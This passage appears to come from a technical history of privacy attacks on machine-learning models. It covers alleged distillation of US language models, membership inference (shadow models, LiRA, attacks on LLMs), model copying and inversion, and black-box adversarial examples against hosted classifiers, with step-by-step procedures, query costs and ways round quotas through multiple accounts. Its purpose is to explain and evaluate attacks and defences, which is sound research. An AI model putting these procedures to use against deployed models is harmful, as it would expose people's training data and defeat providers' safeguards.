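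AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model with about 72 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Five thousand answers are far too few to determine a large model's parameters, but they can train a student model to set out its reasoning.

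In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and had used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and avoid detection. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale and purpose of these campaigns and to the violation of the American companies' terms of use.

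The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released these models in August and September 2025. This casts doubt on the details of the accusation against DeepSeek, but it doesn't settle whether the campaigns took place.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and that some of those companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials had made a similar argument in talks that July. The officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

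The two governments agree that distillation is an ordinary technique, so the dispute is mostly about permission. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones, so unauthorized distillation is at least a breach of contract. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

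The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to share what they find. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that models trained on them are worse. Like rounding in 2016, this protects the model by making its answers less useful, and customers who are wrongly suspected would get the altered answers too.

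## Detecting whose records trained a model, 2017

In October 2016, Shokri and colleagues posted a paper describing the first membership inference attack on machine-learning models, and they presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. The attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether it was in a model's training data. The answer can reveal private information. If a hospital trained a dosing model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone whose record was in the data has that disease.

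Shokri and colleagues wanted to measure only the extra risk that people take when they let someone train a model on their data. They therefore left aside what a model reveals about the whole population, which had made the warfarin attack work even on people whose data was not used in training. Their attack also fits the 2011 privacy category, since it extracts confidential information about the training records without interfering with training.

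### Finding a person in pooled DNA

Geneticists had encountered the same problem in 2008. To find genetic causes of a disease, they compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA commonly varies. Many research groups kept each participant's DNA private but published how common each variant was in the group. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that these pooled figures can identify participants, which the groups had assumed was impossible.

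The test requires the person's own DNA profile, the frequencies in the pool, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. For each position it calculates

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the share of the person's two copies that have the variant (0, 0.5 or 1), P is the variant's frequency in the reference population, and M is its frequency in the pool. D is positive if the person is closer to the pool than to the population.

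A single position gives almost no evidence that someone's DNA is in the pool. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 40% in the population and the pool contains 100 people. A member with two copies of the variant raises the pool's frequency by about 0.6 percentage points, while chance differences between groups of that size are typically about 3.5 points. But her DNA shifts the pool toward her profile at every position, whereas chance differences go both ways and mostly cancel out over many positions. Homer and colleagues therefore averaged D over all positions and checked whether the average was clearly above zero. In their simulations, 10,000 to 25,000 positions were enough to detect someone who had supplied 1% of the DNA.

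Homer and colleagues then made mixtures of real DNA from 41 and from 47 people, and diluted some of them with DNA from 184 others. The test identified all of the 41 or 47 people and nobody who was absent, even when each person supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, it also flagged their close relatives. The researchers were thinking mainly of crime scenes, but they warned that published frequencies do not hide who took part in a study.

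The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, responded by closing public access to pooled frequencies from the studies they funded. Church, Heeney and colleagues (2009) discussed whether this was right in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*. Some researchers thought it came too late, and others thought it would obstruct science to prevent a minimal risk. Later analyses found that the test rarely flags someone outside the pool but may miss many people in it, and that its results depend on how well the reference population matches the pool. Martin Bobrow, a contributor to the 2009 paper, pointed out that an attacker must first obtain a named person's DNA profile.

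In November 2018 the NIH reopened access for most studies. Eric Green reported in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) that the agency knew of no case of anyone using the method outside research on the method itself. The NIH kept extra protections for some studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatizing conditions.

### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues considered their problem essentially the same, except that the attacker has a model's predictions instead of published frequencies. The attacker looks for signs in those predictions that a record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, but a simple confidence cut-off is unreliable because some records are easier to predict than others. A model may be 99% confident about a typical patient who was not in its training data and only 70% confident about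 an unusual patient who was.

The attacker therefore needs examples of how such a model responds to members and to non-members. He can't get them from the target, because he doesn't know who its members are, so he trains imitations of it, called shadow models:

1. He obtains or makes up records similar to the target's training data.
2. He trains several shadow models on different samples of these records.
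3. He queries each shadow model with the records that trained it and with an equal number of other records. He labels the first set of outputs "member" and the second "non-member".
4. He trains a classifier, the attack model, to tell the two sets of outputs apart. He trains a separate one for each class, because confidence scores behave differently from class to class.
5. He sends the record he is interested in to the target and gives the resulting scores to the attack model, which answers "member" or "non-member".

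The attacker can carry out the second step without knowing the target's design, which Google and Amazon did not disclose. He opens an account with the same provider and uploads his own records, and the provider's software chooses a design for him, much as it did for the target's owner. This works if a service turns similar data into models that behave similarly, and the experiments suggest that it does. Shokri and colleagues also used Google's service to train some of the attack models.

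Getting suitable records may be harder. If the attacker knows how common each feature value is, he can make up records by drawing every feature separately at random. He may also have real records of a similar kind, perhaps with errors in them. If he has neither, he can use the target model itself. He starts with a random record, changes some of its features, and keeps each change that raises the model's confidence that the record belongs to a chosen class. Once that confidence is high enough, he has a plausible record.

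Shokri and colleagues made 30,000 purchase records in this way, using an average of 156 queries for each. The total of about 4.7 million queries would have cost at least $2,300 on a model that a Google customer had opened to others. The researchers warned that the method may not work for complicated inputs such as high-resolution photographs. An attacker who has real records or feature frequencies needs only one query to the target for each person he wants to check.

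### Results on Google's and Amazon's services

The largest set of experiments used the shopping histories of 197,324 people. Each record listed which of 600 products the person had bought, and the model predicted the person's shopping style. Shokri and colleagues formed the styles by clustering similar records, which let them vary the number of classes from 2 to 100. Other models predicted the main procedure in a hospital stay, income from census records, the digit in a handwritten image, and types of people from the places they had visited in Bangkok.

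The target models were trained on 10,000 records each, except the Bangkok model, which had 1,200 (or 1,600, according to another passage). Half of the records in each test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the results for models trained by Google, in percent. Attack precision is the share of "member" answers that were correct.

| Data | Classes | Shadow models | Model's accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack precision |
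|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 2 | 20 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 50.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 50 | 98.4 | 92.8 | 51.7 |
| Bangkok locations | 30 | 60 | 100 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 10 | 66.8 | 51.7 | 65.7 |
| Purchases | 2 | 20 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 50.5 |
| Purchases | 10 | 20 | 99.9 | 86.6 | 55.0 |
| Purchases | 20 | 20 | 100 | 78.1 | 59.0 |
| Purchases | 50 | 20 | 100 | 69.3 | 86.0 |
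| Purchases | 100 | 20 | 99.9 | 65.9 | 93.5 |

The attack failed on the census model, nearly failed on the digit model, and did best on purchase models with many classes. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to retain more information about its training data and also returns more scores for the attacker to use. Overfitting may also have contributed, because the purchase models overfitted more as the number of classes grew.

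"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" reports a median accuracy across 100 purchase classes of 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's with default settings. These figures are the precision for the median class. The attack also found nearly all the training records in both cases. The Amazon figure rose to 84% when the service went over the data up to 100 times instead of 10, with stronger regularization.

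They also reported an accuracy of 90% against Google's model when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data. The next table shows why this figure makes the attack look more effective than it was. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Source of the shadow models' data | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real purchase records | 93.5% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Feature frequencies | 79.5% | 99.1% | 87% |
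| Queries to the target | 89.6% | 52.6% | 73% |

The 90% figure is again precision. The attack missed nearly half of the members, so it was right only about 73% of the time, less often than the attack based on feature frequencies. It did worst on rare shopping styles, some with fewer than 30 training records, because the target model had learned too little about them to guide the search for plausible records.

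The attacker's records don't have to be very accurate. On the Bangkok data, replacing 10% of the features with random values lowered precision only from 67.8% to 66.6%, and replacing 20% lowered it to 61.3%.

The hospital data came from public files on stays in Texas between 2006 and 2009, which list diagnoses, causes of injury and procedures. The attack's precision was above 70% for half of the 100 procedures and above 85% for more than 20. Shokri and colleagues concluded that membership inference can put health data at risk. Their experiment shows that a model trained on realistic medical records leaks membership, but it is not a good example of the harm, because someone who has a patient's full discharge record already knows that she was in hospital and why. An attack does more damage when the record looks harmless and membership is secret, as with the dosing model for a single disease.

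### Defences

Shokri and colleagues tested defences on neural networks they had trained themselves. The table shows each network's accuracy on new records and the attack's accuracy in identifying whether a record was in the training data.

| Defence | Purchases: model | Purchases: attack | Hospital: model | Hospital: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal place | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
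| Label only, no scores | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| Moderate regularization | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
| Strong regularization | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

Rounding scores to one decimal place had stopped the reconstruction of faces, but it hardly affected membership inference. This attack uses a single answer rather than tiny differences between thousands of them, and the difference between a score of 0.9 and one of 0.5 is still informative after rounding.

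Even a predicted label alone leaks information about membership, because the model makes more mistakes on new records than on its training records. If a network labels all of its training records and 66% of new ones correctly, an attacker who answers "member" whenever the label is correct will be right about 67% of the time. If the network labels only 55% of new records correctly, the attacker will be right about 73% of the time. These figures almost exactly match the results in the table.

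Regularization discourages large weights during training, which keeps the network from fitting individual records too closely. A moderate amount weakened the attack and made the networks more accurate, so owners had a reason to use it even if they weren't concerned about privacy. With strong regularization, the attack did little better than guessing, but the networks' accuracy fell, by only 3 points on the purchase data and by 20 on the hospital data.

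Google's customers couldn't make this choice because the service hid all its settings. Shokri and colleagues argued that providers who choose a model for their customers should consider how much it will reveal about its training data and warn them about the risk.

### Is overfitting to blame?

Yeom and colleagues worked out how overfitting and membership inference are related. In their version of the test, a coin toss decides whether the attacker gets a random training record or a random record from the population, and he has to say which. His advantage is the share of training records he calls members minus the share of other records he calls members. It is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right.

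Consider again the attacker who answers "member" whenever the model's label is correct. He is right about a training record as often as the model is, and wrong about a new record as often as the model labels it correctly. His advantage is therefore

accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records

which is the usual measure of overfitting. A classifier that overfits always leaks membership, and the attacker needs only one query and no shadow models. Google's model with 100 purchase classes had a gap of 34 points, which would make this attacker right 67% of the time. The shadow-model attack was right 96% of the time because it also used the confidence scores.

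Yeom and colleagues also tested a much simpler attack than shadow training that still uses the scores. It compares the model's error on the record with its average error on the training data, a figure that developers often publish. Both attacks found more than 99% of the members in three sets of images. On small color pictures in 100 classes, the simpler attack's precision was 87%, while Shokri and colleagues reported more than 99% for shadow training. On such pictures in ten classes, the simpler attack's precision was 69% and shadow training's was 72–74%. Neither attack did much better than guessing on handwritten digits.

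The same reasoning applies to the warfarin model's 3-point gap in accuracy between training patients and others. Yeom and colleagues proved that an attacker can use this gap to infer membership, though Shokri and colleagues had thought otherwise. An attacker who has a patient's complete record hides the genotype, runs the inversion attack, and answers "member" if the attack guesses the genotype correctly. His advantage equals the difference in accuracy, so with a 3-point gap he would be right only 51.5% of the time.

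Overfitting is therefore enough for membership inference, but Yeom and colleagues proved that it isn't necessary. Their proof uses a rigged training algorithm that adds a few nonsense inputs with arbitrary labels to the training data for every record, generating them with a secret key. An attacker who shares the key can generate the same inputs for any record and check whether the model returns the arbitrary labels. With three such inputs and ten possible labels, about one in 1,000 non-members would pass by chance. The attacker could identify the training records of image classifiers trained this way, and the classifiers lost very little accuracy on ordinary pictures.

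A company that supplies training software could carry out this attack on its customers. But the proof does not show that an honestly trained model leaks without overfitting. Other experiments provide better evidence for that. Google's purchase model had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than Amazon's two models (34 points against 47 and 50) but leaked more than either, so the type of model matters too. A small average gap can also hide a few passages that the model has memorized, as it did in GPT-2.

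Differential privacy limits the attacker's advantage whatever the cause of the leak. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1, so at ε = 0.1 the attacker is right at most about 55% of the time. Above about ε = 0.69, this limit exceeds 1 and is no longer useful, though the tighter limits described earlier still hold.

### When members are rare

About half of the records in these tests were members, a larger share than most attackers would face. Against Google's purchase model, the attack found 99.4% of the members with a precision of 93.5%, which implies that it also flagged 6.9% of the non-members. At those rates, running the attack on all 197,324 shoppers, of whom 10,000 are members, would flag 9,940 members and about 12,900 non-members, so more than half of the people flagged would be non-members.

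| Share of members among the people checked | Share of flagged people who are members |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 93.5% |
| 1 in 20 (all the shoppers) | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% |

The attack is the same in each row, and a flag multiplies the odds of membership by about 14. An insurer who screens a whole city for patients of one clinic would mostly flag people who had never been there. A man who already thinks there is a 50% chance that his ex-wife was a patient can be fairly sure she was if a single query flags her.

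An attack that flags only 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members has an accuracy of 52% on a test with equal numbers of each, barely better than chance. Among the 197,324 shoppers, however, it would flag 500 members and about 187 non-members, so 73% of those it flagged would be members, compared with 43% for the attack with 96% accuracy.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected to judging attacks by average accuracy, which doesn't show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. They proposed that researchers report the true-positive rate (the share of members flagged) at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did badly on this measure. Their own Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

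LiRA works better partly because it judges each record by its own standard. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks used one threshold for all records. In LiRA, the attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record in question and some without it. The attacker then converts each model's confidence in the correct answer to log-odds, the quantity that Tramèr and colleagues had used to solve for a model's weights. The results form two bell curves, one for models trained with the record and one for models trained without it, and the attacker checks which curve better fits the target model's answer.

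Suppose the log-odds of the correct answer for a certain record average 3 when the record was in the training data and 1 when it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 1 each. The target model gives the correct answer a confidence of 0.95, which is a log-odds of 2.94. That confidence is 6.6 times as likely if the record is a member as if it isn't. For an easy record with averages of 3.1 and 3, the same confidence would give the attacker almost no evidence of membership.

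*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a simple way to estimate how vulnerable a model is to LiRA. The owner divides the model's loss on new records by its loss on training records. Loss measures error while accounting for the model's confidence, so it can differ between the two groups even when the model labels both equally well. The ratio was closely related to LiRA's success, and an owner can monitor it without running any attack.

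### Large language models

LiRA is hard to use on large language models because the attacker has to train many models similar to the target. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) wrote in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that earlier researchers had either avoided this training by using weaker attacks, whose success was close to arbitrary, or tested strong attacks only on small models and datasets.

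They and their co-authors applied LiRA to models with GPT-2's design and 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens from C4, a collection of web text. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

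The weak signal has two common explanations. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers train larger models on more text, with fewer passes over it, so any one passage leaves less of a trace. The 2017 purchase network was trained on its 10,000 records up to 200 times. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that members and non-members overlap. A news report left out of the training data may closely resemble a dozen that were in it.

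The largest model Hayes and colleagues attacked was still small. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, has about 72 times as many parameters. An AUC is also an average over all passages, so a low AUC doesn't rule out that a few passages are easy to identify. Carlini and colleagues had raised the same objection to accuracy. But Hayes and colleagues found that the success of membership inference is less simply related to other measures of privacy than earlier work had suggested.

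### Membership as evidence

In the hospital example, the people in the training data wanted their membership to stay secret. Authors and publishers who suspect that a company trained a model on their work would instead like to run the attack themselves and use the result as evidence.

Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das, Gautam Kamath and Florian Tramèr rejected this use in the title of a 2024 paper, *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*. A later paper that cites it has a more positive title, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). Both titles can be right, because an attack can be correct much more often than chance without proving that a model was trained on a particular book.

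The false-positive rate is hard to measure for a commercial model. If a test flags a novel as training data, a court would want to know how often it flags novels that the model was not trained on. Researchers who train their own models can measure this by retraining without the novel. Nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can do that, and the company usually keeps its training data secret.

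If the substitute is books published after the model was trained, a test that only distinguishes old books from new ones would appear to work very well, because the two groups differ in subject and vocabulary. The model may also have learned about the novel from reviews and quotations, even if the company never used the book itself.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* reports that some researchers now test whole collections instead of single texts. Weak signals add up, as they did in the pooled DNA. If a test has an AUC of only 0.6 on single passages, averaging its scores over 100 independent passages can raise the AUC to 0.99. But a mismatch between the suspected texts and the comparison texts adds up in the same way. Homer and colleagues needed a reference population with the same ancestry as the pool, and an author needs comparison texts that differ from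 her own only in not having been used for training.

She can create such texts if she plans ahead. Before publishing, she writes 1,000 made-up sentences of the same kind, picks one at random, and includes only that one in her work. If a model later assigns the published sentence a higher probability than any of the other 999, either it was trained on a text containing that sentence or a 1-in-1,000 coincidence has occurred. This doesn't help with books already in print.

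## What an attacker can do with queries alone

An attacker with an ordinary account on a prediction service can use a single query to test whether a medical record they already have was used to train the model. With the same access, an attacker who knows only a person's name can recover that person's face from a face recognition model, but this takes about 115,000 queries even for the simplest of the 2015 models. The table compares the attacks of 2014 to 2017 and includes Lowd and Meek's earlier attack on a spam filter.

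| Attack | Access | What came back | What the attacker already knew | Queries | Did later queries depend on earlier answers? | What he learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading a spam filter, 2005 | Emails to a test account | Delivered or blocked | One message of each kind, a word list | 9,000–261,000 in median runs | Yes | A spam message that passes |
| Genotype, 2014 | Queries or the published formula | Predicted dose | Real dose, other features, frequencies, typical error | 3 if one gene is missing, 18 if both are | No | The likeliest genotype |
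| Survey answer, 2015 | Queries (white-box access was more precise) | Label | Most other answers, frequencies, error rates | 2–4 | No | A probable "yes" or "no" |
| Face, 2015 | Queries, for the simplest network | Scores | A name | About 115,000 | Yes | A recognizable face |
| Copying a logistic regression, 2016 | Queries | Scores | Type of model | 41 on average | No | All the weights |
| Copying a decision tree, 2016 | Queries, some with blank features | Label, score, features involved | Type and range of each feature | 1,150–29,609 | Yes | The tree's questions and branches |
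| Membership, 2017 | Queries | Scores | The record, plus similar records or feature frequencies | 1 per person | No | Whether the record trained the model |
| Membership without similar records, 2017 | Queries | Scores | The record | 4.7 million, then 1 per person | Yes | The same, less reliably |

(The figure for faces multiplies the 20,600 queries in one step of the search by the 5.6 steps that the white-box version took on average.)

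Attackers who know more usually need fewer queries. The clearest example is the two rows on membership, which differ only in whether the attacker has a supply of similar records. Having one saves him 4.7 million queries. The attacker who guesses a survey answer needs two to four queries because he knows nearly everything else about his victim. Copying a logistic regression is the exception, since the attacker knows very little and still needs only 41 queries, because every precise score gives him an equation.

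### Probing a spam filter and querying a service

None of these attackers is new by the definitions of 2011. Huang and colleagues described exploratory attackers as probing a detector "to discover information about it or its training data", and their privacy category included someone who probes a released model. Prediction services changed what a query could achieve, but the claim that they created a new kind of attacker is too strong.

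Huang and colleagues listed the obstacles that a real attacker faced in 2011. A spammer can only send the filter an email, which the filter converts into features, and there may be no email that produces the features he wants. He may not see the filter's decision. If the filter uses hundreds of thousands of words as features, he may also need far more queries than he can send, even with a method that theorists call efficient.

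Tramèr and colleagues call such queries indirect. In a direct query, the attacker sets the features, for example by asking the hospital model about a patient with 2.375 earlier admissions. Prediction services offered both kinds. Amazon's queries were indirect by default because the service processed the inputs first, but its scores were precise enough to reveal how it processed them. Lowd and Meek's method fails with indirect queries when the service converts categories into numbers, because the attacker can no longer change a feature gradually. Adaptive retraining, which picks queries near the copy's decision boundary, worked about as well with indirect queries on the linear models that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

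The attackers' purpose had also changed. Spammers wanted to get a message through, while these attackers wanted the information itself, such as a patient's genotype or a free copy of a model.

The 2011 classification covers both, but its influence axis separates attacks only by whether the attacker interferes with training. An attack that doesn't is exploratory, whether the attacker has studied the classifier and its training data or has seen neither and has only a ten-dollar account. The category therefore doesn't help a hospital decide whether it can safely open its model to outside customers.

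### Copying a face model in order to invert it

Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker who can only query a model can also sometimes gain white-box access by copying it. Fredrikson and colleagues had earlier found that white-box access makes inversion much faster.

Their target was the softmax regression trained on photographs of 40 people. They estimated that inverting it directly would take about 800,000 queries for all 40 faces, and did the following instead:

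1. They sent the model 41,216 inputs chosen in advance. A real attacker could submit these as a single batch.
2. They looked for the 412,160 weights that best reproduced the scores, using gradient descent. This took ten hours. The copy's scores differed from the original's by roughly a thousandth.
3. They ran the white-box inversion on the copy, which takes seconds per face and no further queries.

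The resulting faces looked the same as those from the original model. At 70 milliseconds per query, the direct attack would take an estimated 16 hours, while the queries for the copy would take less than one. The total time would fall only from 16 hours to about 11.

The reduction in queries was larger. With all 5.6 steps of the search counted, the direct attack needs about 4.6 million queries for 40 faces, 112 times as many as copying the model. Copying would then take fewer queries even for an attacker who wants a single face.

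It could be cheaper still. For a softmax regression, one suitable query more than the number of features should be enough, which makes 10,305 for images of 10,304 pixels. This number doesn't grow with the number of people, because each query returns a score for everyone. (Tramèr and colleagues describe their system as having too few equations, but they seem to count one equation per query, although each query returned 40 scores.)

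An owner who lets customers query a model but not download it therefore relies on the model being hard to copy. This face model was easy to copy because it had no hidden layers. Nobody in 2016 showed that the two larger face networks were also easy to copy.

The combined attack also casts doubt on rounding as a defence against inversion, because an attacker copying the model can choose inputs whose scores vary more. Neither team tested whether a copy made from coarsely rounded scores would still give recognizable faces.

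### Making hosted classifiers err

The attacks described so far take information. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues used the same kind of access to violate integrity. They tried to make hosted classifiers mislabel images that people could still read, using only the labels the services returned.

Their first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits and received a classifier whose design they couldn't see. The attack then went as follows:

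1. The attacker collects about a hundred images of digits and asks the service to label them.
2. He trains a network of his own, the substitute, on these labels.
3. He shifts each image slightly in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, and asks the service to label the new images. This doubles his collection.
4. He repeats the second and third steps several times.
5. He uses the substitute's gradient to alter images until the substitute mislabels them, and sends the altered images to the service.

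The last step relies on transferability: an image altered to fool one model often fools another with similar decision boundaries.

In one version, the researchers drew the first 100 digits on a laptop's trackpad. Six doublings produced 6,400 images, and MetaMind then mislabelled 78.72% of the altered digits. Starting with 150 images from a standard test set raised this to 84.24%, the figure usually quoted. Six doublings of that set would have required 9,600 queries. With 800 queries, the attack made models trained by Amazon and Google mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of altered digits, respectively. All three services had mislabelled only 5–8% of ordinary digits.

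The substitute could be a poor copy because this attack needed only a rough idea of where the decision boundaries lie. The substitute that began with trackpad drawings recognized only 67% of ordinary digits, and Papernot and colleagues found no strong connection between a substitute's accuracy and the success of the attack. Jagielski and colleagues later argued, however, that an attacker who copies a model to prepare another attack needs high fidelity.

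In the Berkeley classification this is an exploratory integrity attack, like Lowd and Meek's. But a customer with the same account could have copied the model to avoid fees, or tested whether someone's record was in the training data, so we can't infer an attacker's goal from his access. Attackers with the same goal can also have different access, since someone after a patient's genotype can query a dosing model or read its formula in a journal. A classification therefore needs separate axes for what the attacker can do and what he wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later listed query access as a capability of its own.

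### Rounding and hiding scores

A provider can try to make queries less useful to an attacker by rounding the scores it returns. Rounding works best against attacks that depend on tiny differences in those scores. It stopped the direct attack on faces and made most classification trees harder to copy, although for two of the BigML trees it made no difference until the scores were cut to two decimal places. It had no effect on regression trees, because the predicted number already identifies the branch, and it barely weakened membership inference.

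Hiding the scores altogether is a stronger defense. It prevents attackers from solving equations for a model's weights, and with scores hidden, copying a model took up to 100 times as many queries. It does nothing against the black-box attack on survey answers or the attack by Papernot and colleagues, who never used scores.

At first, hiding scores seemed to work fairly well against membership inference. In experiments by Shokri and colleagues, an attacker who couldn't see the scores did no better than one who simply answered "member" whenever the model's label was correct.

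Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that the attacker can do much better by sending altered versions of the record. A model tends to be more confident about its training records, and records it is confident about usually lie far from the decision boundary. The attacker can't see the confidence, but can find out how much the record has to change before the label flips.

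In logistic regression the two quantities are equivalent, because

distance to the boundary = |log-odds of the score| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. The hospital model has weights of 0.3 and 0.8, so ‖w‖ is 0.854. Its seventy-year-old with two earlier admissions has a score of 0.43 and lies 0.35 from the boundary. With a third admission the score is 0.62, and the distance on the other side is 0.59. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected a similar relation in neural networks, and their results support this.

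They measured the distance in two ways. One method starts from an input with a different label and moves along the boundary toward the record, which takes about 2,500 queries for a good estimate. The other adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays the same. The table gives the second method's accuracy with 10,000 queries per record on networks trained on the data that Shokri and colleagues used, where guessing would give 50%.

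| Data | "Member" if the label is correct | Attack with scores | Attack with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Bangkok locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census incomes | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

On the first three datasets, the attacker recovered most or all of what he had lost when the scores were removed. On the census data, he had lost little.

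The same experiments tested a more elaborate defence, MemGuard, which alters a model's scores to confuse attackers but leaves the predicted label unchanged. MemGuard reduced the accuracy of the attack that used scores to 50% on all four datasets, but had no effect on the attack that used labels. The 50% result should have been a warning, because an attacker who ignored the scores and checked only whether the label was correct would have reached 67% on the purchase data. MemGuard's developers had tested it against attacks tuned on undefended models. Smith and colleagues found that tests of defences against model inversion had the same weakness.

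An attacker who sees only labels is at some disadvantage. *OSLO* (2024) reports that earlier label-only attacks usually need many queries and find few members when the attacker can tolerate very few false positives. It presents a "one-shot" attack, which sends the target one query for each record.

Changing how the model is trained offers better protection than hiding its scores, but not every change helps. Developers often train image classifiers on shifted copies of each picture to reduce overfitting. In one experiment this raised accuracy on new pictures from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the attack that used the model's scores, but it strengthened an attack that queried the model with shifted copies, because the model had learned to recognize those as well. Only strong regularization and differential privacy consistently reduced the leak, and both made the models less accurate. Differentially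 private training matched the accuracy of an undefended model only with an ε above 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. The best compromise was to train a model on public data and then adapt it to the private data with differential privacy.

### Prices, quotas and suspicious customers

Providers can also limit the number of queries. The next table applies two limits from the period to several attacks: Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction and Google's cap of 100 queries a day per user across its demonstration models.

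| Attack | Queries | Cost | Days at 100 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of one person, with scores | 1 | $0.0001 | 1 |
| One survey answer | 4 | $0.0004 | 1 |
| Copy of a logistic regression | 41 | $0.004 | 1 |
| Substitute for a digit classifier | 800 | $0.08 | 8 |
| Membership of one person, labels only | 2,500 | $0.25 | 25 |
| Copy of the face model | 41,216 | $4.12 | 413 |
| One face without a copy | 115,000 | $11.50 | 1,150 |

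The price of queries would stop almost no attackers. It matters mainly for attacks on many people at once and for inverting the larger face networks, where a single face would cost thousands of dollars. Screening 10,000 people for membership costs $1 if the model returns scores and $2,500 if it returns only labels, so checking one person costs at most 25 cents. Raising the price also drives away honest customers and gives those who stay more reason to copy the model.

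A strict daily quota would slow the attacks at the bottom of the table, but not those at the top. An attacker could also get around a per-account quota by opening many accounts. With 50, they could copy the face model in nine days. Choquette-Choo and colleagues rejected query limits as a defence for this reason, and added that their attacks beat the simple label check by 4 percentage points even with fewer than 100 queries per record.

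The remaining option is to recognize attackers by their queries. Huang and colleagues suggested in 2011 that a defender might identify an attacker's queries and send misleading answers, though they knew of no proven defence against evasion. Some later attacks should be easy to spot, because estimating a gradient takes thousands of queries with nearly identical images, and copying a model with random inputs means submitting records of patients who are very unlikely to exist. Papernot and colleagues replied that colluding users could divide the queries among themselves, but they did not test this against a detector.

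The companies accused of distilling American language models allegedly did much the same through intermediaries. The US agencies' advice to send suspected distillers subtly worse answers resembles the 2011 suggestion. Providers of language models have few alternatives, because they can withhold scores but not the written answers, which honest customers pay for and competitors can use to train their own models.

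Detection is least likely to work against the attacks that need the fewest queries. An attacker can use the model's confidence scores to test whether a patient's record was in the training data by sending a single complete, realistic record, which is the same query a doctor would send when asking the model about that patient.

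## How two research surveys reclassified attacks, 2016 to 2018

Two surveys included the new attacks in a general classification. Nicolas Papernot, who had led the attack on MetaMind, posted the first with three co-authors in November 2016, a month after the membership inference paper appeared. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari posted the second in December 2017. Papernot's group started from the traditional goals of computer security, while Biggio and Roli extended the Berkeley axes. Both surveys appeared in final form in 2018.

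### Goals and stages

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, classified attacks in two ways. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of paper that puts existing research in order.)

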